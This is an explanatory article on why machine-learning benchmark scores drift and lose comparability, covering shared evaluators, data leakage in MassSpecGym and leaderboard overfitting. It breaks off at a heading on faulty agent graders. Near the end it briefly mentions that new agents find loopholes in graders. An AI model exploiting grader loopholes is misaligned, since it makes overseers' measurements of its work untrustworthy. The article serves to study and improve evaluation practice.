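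ImageNet's progress came mostly in large steps, but rival methods today often score much closer together. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on self-improving agents and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. When they repeated the whole improvement process and the test, the typical standard deviation of a method's score was 1.7 points on SpreadsheetBench and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. If this variation follows a bell curve, a method that is truly 3.4 points better will lose a single head-to-head comparison about 8% of the time on SpreadsheetBench and 28% on Terminal-Bench. A method with a true lead of 20 points would almost never lose on either.

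With more than two contenders the odds get worse. Zeng and colleagues drew one run at random for each of four methods and checked whether the best one came first:

| Benchmark | Best method came first | All four in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 24% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 67% | 33% |
| OfficeQA | 51% | 29% |
| Terminal-Bench | 33% | 8% |
| Pure guessing | 25% | 4% |

These rankings come from within one pipeline, so they show only the effect of luck. Differences in how a pipeline treats each model add to that effect. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) gives an example from root-cause analysis, in which a program works out which part of a large software system caused a failure. On two applications, the methods CIRCA and RCD swapped ranks depending on which table of input data the code read, and each method's lead was too large to be due to chance. In another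 case, a duplicated column header made one method return the columns in their original order instead of ranking them. This caused the only statistically supported reversal between published methods on the first release of one benchmark, and the reversal disappeared once the researchers removed the header.

Hardt writes that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. He also worries that a worse model may rank higher because it was better prepared for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same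 training for a benchmark before testing it, which brings the rankings into closer agreement. However, this measures a model's potential after training, and most people use models without further training.

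## How do fixed splits and shared evaluation code keep scores comparable?

Rerunning old models shows how much of a past gain was real, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that when Meta introduced LLaMA, it had to copy the scores of the rival models PaLM and Chinchilla from their developers' reports because neither model was publicly available. Benchmark owners can remove much of the need for reruns by giving everyone the same test items and grading code from the start.

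### From a list of items to a score

The owners first publish an identifier for every item in the training, validation and test sets, along with a checksum of the data. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost always changes the string. Researchers whose copy produces the published checksum know that they have the same data as everyone else. Checksums would have exposed the two versions of the 2014 English–German translation test that were in circulation.

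A loader is a small program that downloads the data and returns the official split, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the split from a description such as "70/10/20". For the ETT forecasting datasets, that description could mean two different test periods.

A single evaluator then accepts predictions in a set format and computes the metric, so two teams can't use different formulas under the same name. If the evaluator also has the list of test identifiers, it can reject incomplete submissions. For example, a forecasting model run on ETTh2 with a batch size of 512 would have produced predictions for only 2,560 of the 2,785 windows, and its developers would have received an error message instead of an inflated score.

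Loaders and evaluators change too, so researchers record a pinned version of each, meaning an exact release or commit that others can install later. Without this record, readers can mistake a higher score caused by a bug fix in the evaluator for an improvement in the model.

Finally, the owners run the evaluator on saved predictions that they have scored by hand, and repeat this after every change to the code. In the earlier film example, a test on the user who liked two films would catch a library that divides by the length of the list. It would miss a switch between the other two methods because both give that user the same score, so the test also needs the user with 50 liked films.

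### The Open Graph Benchmark

*Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark built around a loader and an evaluator. The benchmark (OGB) covers 15 datasets of graphs, which are networks of connected points, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. One command downloads a dataset, and another returns the lists of training, validation and test items. The evaluator prints the input format it requires and then computes the dataset's metric.

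Molecular data shows why a standard loader was necessary. Researchers had agreed to use a scaffold split, which divides molecules by structural framework so that the test molecules differ from the training ones. But each group had written its own code for the split, and the versions differed so much that Hu and colleagues considered the published results not directly comparable. OGB adopted the most challenging version.

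The choice of split has a large effect on scores. In the OGB dataset ogbg-molhiv, models predict whether a molecule stops HIV from replicating. The metric is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above an inactive one, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 77.1% on the official split and 82.7% on a random split of the same proportions. That difference is about five times the 1.1 points separating the two network designs that Hu and colleagues compared using the same input features. On a dataset of protein networks, using a random split raised the score by more than 20 points.

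Researchers give OGB's evaluator the correct labels along with their predictions, so a program that dropped the last batch from both could still get a score. An evaluator that kept its own copy of the labels would detect the missing examples.

In OGB's ogbg-code dataset, a model had to predict a function's name from its code, but the name had leaked into the input. OGB's developers released the repaired dataset under a new name, ogbg-code2, so readers can tell which one a score refers to. *GraphBench* (2025), a newer benchmark inspired partly by OGB, has one loader for all its datasets and comes as a software package that its developers can update continuously. That is convenient, but researchers who install it a year apart may get different test data, so they need to name the release they used.

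### Numbered task versions

Shared evaluation code has to cover more steps for language models than for graph models, which take their input straight from the data loader. For a language model, the code also has to supply a prompt and extract the answer from the output.

Biderman and colleagues, who develop EleutherAI's harness, compare the spread of a benchmark to a game of telephone, in which researchers lose details as they reimplement each other's procedures. For example, MMLU's official score is an average over all questions, and averaging the 57 subject scores instead can move the result by several points.

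Changing the prompt can shift a model's score by many points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Mixtral-8x7B scored 81.3% when the prompt listed the answer options and 56.7% when it did not. GPT-NeoX-20B did better without the list, scoring 38.0%, compared with 26.6% with it.

lm-evaluation-harness stores each benchmark as a task, with a configuration file that sets the data, prompt and metric. Its *Task Configuration Reference* tells contributors to raise the task's version number for any breaking change and to document the change. A researcher can alter the prompt by editing one line, and can show others exactly what changed by publishing the file and the harness version. Biderman and colleagues say that naming the task and the code version has become a de facto reporting standard.

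When the developers who train large models agree on an evaluation procedure, the harness uses it by default, even if it differs from the benchmark creators' official code. One reason Biderman and colleagues give is that these developers are harder to influence than people who mainly evaluate models. Following the developers keeps new scores consistent with the ones they report, but gives companies some control over how outsiders test their models.

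Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives each task a version such as 3-A. Under its *Task Versioning* rules, the number rises when new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when users have to call the task differently. The package also has its own version number, which is a poor guide to comparability because the *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a fix to the scoring or data loading as a patch, the smallest kind of release.

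Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an older version of a task, which an evaluator needs to do for a bridging run. It also says that results with the same comparability number are comparable. This is true as far as the task is concerned, but two runs with the same number could have used different hosts.

Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* describes a three-part version number in which the first two parts identify a branch of the code and the third rises with each patch. Readers need all three parts, because "version 2.0" alone could refer to several states of the data. All these schemes also depend on a maintainer noticing changes, which is harder when they happen outside the benchmark, as with the web material behind some of Terminal-Bench's tasks.

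### What readers can check

Even with the same code, it matters who runs the model and who sees the test items:

| Source of the score | What a reader can check | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the public test | The grading, if the developer publishes the code and the model's outputs | That the published run was typical and not the best of many |
| Organiser reruns every model on public items | That all models had the same prompts and grading; single answers, if the organiser publishes them | That the common set-up suits every model |
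| Organiser keeps the test or its answers hidden | That one grader scored all entries | The quality of the hidden material and of the grading |

Central reruns are the most open of the three when the organiser publishes everything, as Mai and Liang did for MMLU. But they cost money and require access to the model. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies don't let outsiders see the token probabilities that some standard tests need, so an evaluator has to change the method or rely on the developer's number.

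Hiding the test set helps protect against training on it but makes the evaluation less open. If participants submit only predictions, even the organiser can't see how they produced them. If the organiser instead runs a model that a company serves over the internet, the company receives the hidden questions, though not the answers.

### Defects and upkeep

Shared code needs a lot of maintenance. Zhao and colleagues collected the problems that users of the 57 harnesses in their study had reported on GitHub up to January 2026. They classified 16,560 reports that concerned running an evaluation, using a language model to help and checking its labels against their own. Missing features accounted for 24.3% of these reports, poor documentation for 20.3%, and missing checks on inputs or outputs for 17.2%.

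Two smaller groups are more directly relevant to drift. About 1,370 reports, or 8.3%, concerned code that ran normally but gave wrong results. About 1,250, or 7.6%, concerned outside software, data or services that had changed or stopped working. In one case, users of EleutherAI's harness lost access to a dataset after a change on the site that hosted it, although nobody had changed the harness.

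The figures count reports and do not measure how much damage each problem did. A missing feature may annoy hundreds of people, while a scoring error that produces plausible numbers may go unreported. For example, a function meant to measure overlap between image regions computed recall instead, and the error went unreported until a user checked it. Wrong results are therefore probably more common than the 8.3% figure suggests.

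Zhao and colleagues recommend recording the exact versions of all datasets and packages in a file, and adding a test that stops the harness at once if any outside material has changed. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses offered a container image, which packages the harness with all the software it needs to run. Users of the other 45 have to install the supporting software themselves and may end up with different versions.

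### Recording the pipeline with the score

A version number is useful to readers only if someone publishes it with the score. Every Eval Ever, a project by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, provides a common format for publishing the two together. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the four parts of each record: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they ran it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. Contributors can add the model's individual answers. A converter translates results from EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect into this format.

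Nobody can delete or overwrite a record unnoticed, and if two results conflict, both stay visible. This would have made the LLaMA-65B discrepancy on MMLU much easier to investigate. But contributors may leave fields blank, and most do. Among about 230,000 results, fewer than a quarter include the temperature, and model providers named the platform that served the model only 2% of the time. When the team reran some of HELM's tests, most scores matched the official ones, and they traced the exceptions to faults in the procedure. This is a best case, because HELM publishes unusually detailed records.

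*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The cards flag missing settings and incomplete documentation, show whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and mark where sources conflict. They also replace the benchmark name with a full path. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

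The cards cover about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% are missing at least one setting needed for a rerun. Reuel and colleagues can identify the missing settings but can't recover them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That figure may overstate how often scores disagree in general, since people have more reason to rerun a score they doubt.

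### Standard splits and random splits

If everyone uses one fixed split, every ranking depends on the same test items. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits* (2019), Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick examined this dependence for part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The standard split of a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles uses sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. According to *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), Gorman and Bedrick found that the ranking on this split differed noticeably from the rankings on random splits of the same articles. They recommended random splits for comparing models.

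Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that standard and random splits both give overly optimistic estimates of performance. They trained models for seven language tasks and tested them on standard splits where available, on random splits, and on adversarial splits, which make the test texts as different from the training texts as possible. They then tested the models on new samples of similar text, such as news from another agency or a later year.

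The table shows four of the tasks. Each score is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model removes. If the baseline is guessing, which is right half the time, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

| Task | Standard | Random | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Spotting two swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
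| Writing headlines | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Classifying news | none | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance in all seven tasks, and they could also favour the wrong model. Removing the tagger's last layer lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930, a statistically significant improvement. Drawing more random splits would have made researchers more confident in the version that did worse on new text.

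Different people labelled the new tagging sample, so some of the drop may come from their labelling habits, as Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge. The other tasks don't have this problem.

Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which of the available texts ended up in the test set, while new samples show whether it holds for texts from elsewhere. Benchmark owners could support either check and keep scores comparable by publishing ten random splits as lists of identifiers, or several independent test sets, which Søgaard and colleagues prefer. Drift would return if each team drew its own random split. The main obstacle is computation, because each new split requires retraining every model, which is easy for a small tagger but infeasible for a large language model.

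### Overfitting to a fixed test

A fixed test also becomes less reliable as people reuse it. Suppose a server holds the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and returns exact scores. A participant can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals every correct answer after about 100 submissions. Honest participants unintentionally do something similar when they keep every small change that raises their score.

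Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits the effect of overfitting by showing scores on one part of the test set during the contest and using the rest for the final ranking. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) used this split to measure overfitting in one of its author's own entries. The competition task was to measure muscles in ultrasound images, with 103 images used for the public scores and 206 for the final ones.

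Of 20 late corrections that Kooklan tried, 9 moved the final score in the same direction as the public one, about what chance would produce. The corrections in the submitted entry improved its public error score by 0.0092 but made its final score 0.0003 worse. Larger changes were more reliable, with 23 of the 29 that moved the public score by at least 0.01 moving the final score in the same direction. These results come from a single entry, but competition reports rarely measure overfitting.

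*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed giving participants less information. The server compares each submission's score with the participant's best released score. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the server releases it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.01 and a released error rate of 0.24, a submission with an error rate of 0.236 gets 0.24 again, while one with 0.228 gets 0.23. Changing one answer in 1,000 therefore doesn't change the released score unless the submission is already at the threshold.

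Blum and Hardt proved that with the Ladder algorithm, for k submissions and n test items, the gap between the leaderboard and the best submission's true error rate grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case gap grows with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only 26%.

The guarantee is still loose for a small test. With 100 submissions and 1,000 items, the expression is 0.17, or 17 percentage points, before multiplying by a constant, which is too large to confirm a gain of 1 or 2 points. But this is the worst case. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard gave nearly the same results because the participants had hardly overfitted.

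The Ladder works only if the organiser keeps the answers secret. Many language-model benchmarks publish theirs, so developers can test in private as often as they like. Developers can also adapt their models to the harness itself. Biderman and colleagues report that, because the Open LLM Leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, some people trained models to match the separators that particular versions of it put into prompts.

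### Hidden, public and reserve items

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, combine several of these safeguards in a benchmark of 1,670 questions about Thai law, drawn from court decisions in 17 areas. They keep 500 questions hidden for the leaderboard and test every model themselves. They publish another 498, chosen in the same way, for developers to practise on. The remaining 672 are a reserve in case the hidden questions leak.

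Comparing scores on the public and hidden sets can also help detect training on the public questions. For 13 models with public weights, the two scores differed by an average of 0.05 points out of 10 and never by more than 0.16. If a new model does much better on the public set than on the hidden one, its developers have probably trained it on the public questions. The normal gap is less certain for the other models, because most of them answered each question only once, while the 13 answered three times.

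This check would miss some kinds of contamination. The reference answers come word for word from the courts' decisions, and a language model may have been trained on those decisions. It would then have an advantage on both sets, so the gap between its scores would stay small.

In the main ranking, each model searches a collection of Thai laws. Outsiders can't reproduce this ranking because Akarajaradwong and colleagues have not released the collection or the evaluation code. They can use the public questions only to test a model from memory or with the relevant laws already in the prompt.

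The reserve could not supply a new hidden set with the same mix of questions. The hidden set has 29 or 30 questions from each area, but securities and finance has only 56 in total, which leaves at most 27 for the public set and the reserve together. If the current hidden set leaked, its replacement would be a somewhat different test, and the models would need a bridging run.

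## What went wrong on a benchmark that already had fixed splits and shared metrics?

MassSpecGym, a benchmark for identifying molecules, has had a fixed split, fixed answer options and standard metrics since its release in 2024. Even so, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on it before May 2026. The count doesn't show how many of those papers reached a wrong conclusion, and the faults differ greatly in size. Several of the auditors had created MassSpecGym or built models that they criticise. They recommend their own models as replacements, but they have released the code and weights for others to check.

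### Identifying a molecule from its fragments

A tandem mass spectrometer weighs a molecule, breaks it up and weighs the pieces. The resulting spectrum lists the masses of the fragments and how strongly the instrument detected each one. Chemists use spectra to work out which substances a biological sample contains. MassSpecGym has about 231,000 spectra of known molecules, including 17,556 in the test set. Laboratories often measured the same molecule several times, so the test spectra come from only about 3,000 molecules.

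In the retrieval task, a model receives a spectrum and ranks up to 256 candidate molecules, one of which is correct. In the generation task, it receives a spectrum and has to produce the molecule's structure. Each task has an easier version in which the model also receives the chemical formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element in the molecule. Accuracy below is the share of spectra for which the model's first answer is correct, in the easier version unless stated otherwise.

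A random split would fill the test set with near-copies of training molecules. MassSpecGym's creators avoided this by measuring the distance between two molecules, roughly in chemical bonds:

distance = bonds in A + bonds in B − 2 × bonds in their largest common structure

If two molecules have 20 and 22 bonds and share 17, their distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 17 = 8. Every test molecule must be more than 10 away from every training molecule, so these two have to be on the same side of the split.

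This rule is much stricter than most benchmarks' rules, but it applies only to MassSpecGym's own data. Developers also train on molecules from other sources.

### Test information from outside the dataset

Most generation models use an encoder to predict a molecule's fingerprint from its spectrum and a decoder to turn the fingerprint into a structure. A fingerprint is a list of yes-or-no entries that record which substructures a molecule contains. Few molecules have measured spectra, so developers often train the encoder on artificial spectra from a simulator, which is also a trained model. Test information can leak into the encoder's training if the simulator was trained on test spectra or if it produces artificial spectra of the test molecules.

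Liu and colleagues measured both leaks with a simulator called GLACIER and a popular encoder called MIST. They trained one copy of GLACIER on the official training set and another on all the data, including the test set. Each copy then simulated spectra for about 4 million outside molecules, either with or without the test molecules added. These are MIST's retrieval scores after training on each collection:

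| Simulator trained on | Test molecules left out | Test molecules added |
|---|---|---|
| Training set only | 40.31% | 43.16% |
| All the data | 43.42% | 47.01% |

The two leaks together added 6.7 points. The test molecules made up less than 0.1% of the simulated collection, but including them added about 3 points. MIST scored only 9.57% without any simulated spectra, so most of the improvement did not depend on either leak.

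This is leakage, not drift, because the test and its conditions were the same for all four encoders. Finding it requires examining the training data, including the data used to train the simulator.

Even the clean score of 40.31% doesn't show how well MIST would handle molecules as unfamiliar as the official split was meant to provide. The 4 million outside molecules only had to be more than 2 away from every test molecule, while the split requires more than 10.

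FRIGID, a generation model, had a subtler problem. Its encoder was trained on simulated spectra of molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test molecules, although exact matches were excluded. Its accuracy was first reported as 18.29%, but it scored 9.05% with an encoder trained on the 4 million molecules instead.

*LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (2026) gives an idea of how similar the original encoder's training molecules could be to test molecules. It compares 100 test molecules with that training data by Tanimoto similarity, the number of fingerprint features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. The median similarity to the nearest training molecule was 0.903 for test molecules classed as familiar and 0.817 even for those classed as unfamiliar.

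Leakage may not explain all of the drop in FRIGID's score, because the new encoder also used a different simulator and far more molecules. The test set also changed, since the first evaluation left out 474 spectra of molecules with elements that the encoder didn't support. Even if FRIGID had failed on all of them, its original score on the full test set would have been 17.8%, so the missing spectra explain at most half a percentage point of the drop.

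Decoders can also learn from molecules similar to those in the test set, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this accounts for much of the reported progress in generation. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that such molecules raise scores but by less when the training set is larger. A decoder trained on 2.5 million molecules scored 7.95% when they excluded only exact matches, and 6.41% when they also excluded molecules with a similarity of 0.7 or more to any test molecule. With 50 million molecules, the same change lowered the score only from 9.50% to 8.99%. Adding every test molecule to the larger collection raised the score to just 9.56%. However, the encoder had been trained on molecules fairly similar to the test molecules, which may have hidden part of the effect.

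The harder version of each task withholds the formula, but some papers gave their models the true formula and reported the results as if they hadn't. Knowing the formula makes retrieval much easier. Guessing among only the candidates with the right formula, instead of all of them, raises accuracy from 0.43% to 12.98%. MIST, which requires a formula as input, scored 32.14% with formulas predicted from the spectra and 52.84% with the true ones. Supplying the true formula is leakage, and it also causes drift when a paper compares the result with the scores of models that didn't have it.

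### Recognising the answer by how it is written

Chemists often write molecules as strings of text called SMILES, and one molecule can have several valid strings. For example, ethanol can be CCO or OCC. The software package RDKit can rewrite any string in a standard form. MassSpecGym used RDKit on the wrong candidates, known as decoys, but left the correct answers in the formatting of the databases they came from. A model could therefore look for the candidate written in a different style.

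To see how far this would get a model, Liu and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell correct answers from decoys by their strings alone. It never received a spectrum. They also tested two models that did use the spectra, and then repeated all three tests after rewriting every string with RDKit:

| Model | Mixed formats | Uniform format |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, no spectrum | 99.66% | 8.20% |
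| DreaMS with ChemBERTa | 82.41% | 6.70% |
| Two-stage Chemformer | 63.89% | 7.60% |

Random guessing scores 3.06%. Once the formats matched, both models that used the spectra scored slightly below the classifier that didn't, so their earlier high scores had come almost entirely from the formatting.

This was a flaw in the original design. Every model received the same faulty candidate lists, so there was no drift, and a common rerun would have reproduced the 82.41%. Repairing the flaw makes drift possible. Someone who compared the old 82.41% with MIST's 40.31% on the corrected lists would think that retrieval had become half as accurate.

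### An encoder that did better in batches

Many developers of generation models focused on the decoder and reused a MIST encoder that someone else had trained. Liu and colleagues found two separate problems with this practice: a bug in MIST's code and a set of weights that nobody could reproduce.

The bug affects spectra that the encoder processes in batches. Spectra have different numbers of peaks, so the code adds blank entries to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. MIST then gives each entry a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ. The code should have added minus infinity to the score of each blank, which would have made its weight zero. Instead it added 1, which multiplied eˢ by about 2.7. If a spectrum has six real peaks and four blanks, all with a score of 0 before the addition, the blanks receive 64% of the total weight. A spectrum processed alone has no blanks, so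 the bug doesn't affect it.

One would expect this to make the encoder worse. But with the MIST weights released alongside a generation model called DiffMS, accuracy was much higher in batches. These are the results when MIST supplied fingerprints to a decoder called MolForge:

| Encoder weights | Spectra per batch | Fingerprint similarity to the truth | Generation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released with DiffMS | 24 | 0.812 | 31.75% |
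| Released with DiffMS | 1 | 0.457 | 10.73% |
| Documented replacement | not specified | 0.433 | 3.29% |

The first two rows use the same weights, so the 21-point difference comes from how the evaluator ran the model. If two papers used different batch sizes without reporting them, comparing their scores would mean comparing two pipelines. The other 7.4 points appeared when the encoder changed. Liu and colleagues consider the high scores consistent with leaked test data, but the documented training procedure did not reproduce those scores, so the cause remains unknown.

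Reusing an encoder saves work and can make comparisons between decoders fairer. But a developer who copies the code and weights also copies the bug, any leaked information and the default batch size, and may then credit the high score to the new decoder. The published result and working program make the set-up look well tested to the next developer. Some copies of MIST are even harder to check because they calculate the correct adjustment for blank entries but apply the wrong one.

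Fixes also have to spread from one model to another. According to *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation*, FRIGID and another generation model, MS-GPT, use the same encoder weights. *GEMS* (2026), a newer model, also uses an encoder released with FRIGID, and corrects the handling of blanks for spectra of molecules that carry a sodium ion. If a paper says only "we used MIST", readers can't tell which weights and corrections it used.

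### One set of predictions with several scores

Papers could report different scores for identical predictions because they used different metric settings. To decide whether a prediction is correct, evaluators compare InChIKeys, 27-character codes computed from the predicted and true structures. The first 14 characters describe which atoms are connected, and the rest include their arrangement in space. Mass spectra usually can't distinguish molecules that differ only in that arrangement, so the recommended rule compares just the first 14 characters. Comparing all 27 characters lowered FRIGID's accuracy from 9.05% to 4.97%.

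Other metrics also depended on their settings. The table gives results for the same FRIGID predictions:

| Metric | Reference setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 9.05% | 4.97% |
| Average similarity to the correct molecule | 0.387 | 0.319 |
| Average distance from the correct molecule | 12.60 | 37.99 |

The distances differ so much because the software calculates them exactly only below a chosen threshold. Above it, the software uses an approximation, because exact distances are very slow to calculate. The reference threshold is 15, but the DiffMS paper had used 100, so the paper on FOAM, a later generation model, recalculated the DiffMS results. Without that recalculation, a newer model tested at 15 could have seemed three times as close to the correct answers as DiffMS without being any better.

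These differences are drift in the strict sense, and they don't always favor the newer model. The MS-BART paper reports accuracy under the stricter 27-character rule in the main text and under the more lenient 14-character rule in an appendix. Copying the main-text score into a table of 14-character scores would make MS-BART look worse than it was.

Drift in the test items also affected a broader dispute, in which Khoo and Barzilay argued in 2026 that a simple search for the most similar training spectrum outperforms machine-learning methods. Their code skipped any test spectrum whose formula didn't occur in the training set, when it should have counted it as a failure for the search. On one of their own splits of MassSpecGym, the code scored the search on only 6,571 of 16,042 test spectra, while MIST was also scored on the harder ones. Their random split also had leakage, because 95.3% of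 its test spectra came from molecules in the training set.

Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues ran a later version of the search on the full official test set. It scored 13.13% in retrieval, above the 9.57% that MIST scored when trained without simulated spectra but far below the 40.31% that MIST scored when trained with them. Khoo and Barzilay were therefore right that a simple search can beat a well-known neural network, but the results contradict their further claim that more training data was unlikely to help.

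### The repairs in version 1.5

MassSpecGym v1.5 puts every candidate into the same text format, which removes the formatting shortcut. It also provides corrected code and newly trained weights for MIST, two simulators, a formula predictor and another spectrum encoder. Developers can use these instead of the faulty MIST weights or a simulator trained on test spectra.

New collections of 2.5 million and 50 million molecules for training decoders exclude any molecule with a similarity of 0.7 or more to a test molecule. The metrics come with exact settings and software versions. The maintainers also ask for 99.9% confidence intervals, such as the interval from 8.35% to 9.74% for FRIGID's 9.05%.

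To enter the leaderboard, developers submit their results, their code and a form listing their training data, how they filtered it and which components they reused. A script then checks for known faults, and a language model writes a review. A serious failure blocks the entry unless a maintainer documents a reason to override it, and warnings need a maintainer's approval. In one published example, this process caught the MIST bug and test molecules that had leaked into the training data with a different spatial arrangement.

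The maintainers also read the paper, since a script can miss that a model uses the true formula. If they rerun a model and its main score differs by more than half a point, the developer has to explain why. But they can accept a model without public weights, so readers may still have to trust some scores that nobody else has reproduced.

The rules require developers to exclude exact test molecules from the training data but let them keep close relatives. For claims that a model generalises, the auditors advise excluding close relatives too, and reporting accuracy separately for test molecules with nearer and more distant neighbours in the training data. On a leaderboard that accepts models trained with or without close relatives, a single overall score can't show how much a model benefited from them.

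The corrected generation scores are far lower, but Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues say that the ranking of methods barely changes, which is true of most of their table. The exception is first place. MolForge's inflated score of 31.75% would have put it ahead of FRIGID's original 18.29%, but after the corrections FRIGID leads with 9.05% and MolForge is second with 3.29%.

### Problems that remain

Models can still gain accuracy from the candidate lists without using the spectra. Chemists are more likely to have measured well-known molecules than obscure ones, so correct answers tend to be better known than the decoys. Ranking the candidates in the default order of PubChem, the public database that supplied the decoys, puts the correct molecule first 49.98% of the time. This beats the best legitimate model in the corrected retrieval table, and the uniform text format does not prevent this shortcut.

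One remedy is to choose decoys with properties similar to those of the correct answer. *Confronting spurious evaluations of computational methods in small molecule mass spectrometry* (Gupta and Skinnider, 2026) tested this on MassSpecGym, and the score of a model given no spectra fell from competitive to nearly random. Version 1.5 doesn't include such decoys.

*Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5* (Xue, Wu and Zhang, 2026) advises developers to replace every spectrum with the same constant input and check that accuracy falls, but the result depends heavily on the constant. A retrieval system that scored 31.05% without the formula scored 2.79% with blank spectra, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on the spectra. With the average training spectrum, it still scored 13.75%. A blank spectrum is unlike anything in the training data and may break the system,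 so testing with one can make a model look more dependent on the spectra than it is. A separate model given only the candidates scored 7.87%, compared with 0.40% for random guessing.

Repeated measurements of one molecule cause another problem, because models tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. In the first stage of the same system, 64% of the molecules with at least four test spectra had a wrong answer for every spectrum, compared with the 19% expected if errors were spread randomly. Version 1.5 nevertheless calculates its confidence intervals as if the spectra were independent. With an average of about six spectra per molecule and errors this clustered, the intervals should probably be at least twice as wide.

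Comparisons can also depend on whether each spectrum or each molecule gets equal weight. Xue and colleagues found that one retrieval model led another by 3.5 points when they weighted spectra equally, but by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points when they weighted molecules equally.

The distance rule behind the split will be a problem for future editions. If molecule A is within 10 of B, and B is within 10 of C, all three must stay on the same side, even if A and C are very different. A larger library has more molecules that can link groups together. MassSpecGym's creators chose the rule for about 29,000 molecules. *Critical Mass* (Oga, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 227,690 molecules from newer public libraries and found that 95.5% formed one linked group. The rule doesn't allow that group to be divided, so at most 4.5% of the library is available for testing.

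Those molecules are also unusually heavy. Two small molecules have few bonds that can differ, so they easily fall within 10 of each other and join the large group. A randomly chosen molecule outside the group is heavier than one inside it 88.1% of the time, and heavier molecules break up in more complicated ways. Existing MassSpecGym scores are unaffected as long as the published test list stays the same. But if the maintainers applied the same rule to today's libraries, the new test set would contain heavier molecules, and an unchanged model could score lower on it.

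## What happens when the shared evaluation code is itself faulty?

Shared evaluation code prevents two teams from grading differently, but if the code has a fault, there may be no second score to reveal it. The fault can also affect some entries more than others. Yangze Liu audited two carefully maintained agent leaderboards in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (November 2026), using only files that the maintainers had made public. One was HAL, a Princeton project that runs many agents in a common harness and publishes their logs (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The other was τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Liu found four errors, each of which had produced plausible numbers.

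### Why agent tests are more exposed than question sets

Grading an agent is more complicated than grading a multiple-choice question, where a program only has to find a letter in one reply. In the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up flights and change bookings in a database. Afterwards, the grader carries out a reference list of correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's database matches. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

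Grading starts only if an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, ends in a way the programmers foresaw. Otherwise, the software may store a zero that looks like an ordinary failure. The logs have several layers because one request to a model can pass through several programs that each record it. The grader also works in the same simulated airline as the agent, so the grader's actions can end up in the agent's log.

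Graders change often, partly because agents change. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that new agents find loopholes, new readings of the instructions and unexpected valid solutions, which lead to bug reports and new task versions. τ-bench came out in 2024 and τ²-bench in June 2025. τ³-bench, which includes task fixes from users, followed in March 2026, according to the news page of Victor Barres, τ²-bench's first author. Old results often stay posted after such changes.

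### Half the episodes never reached the grader

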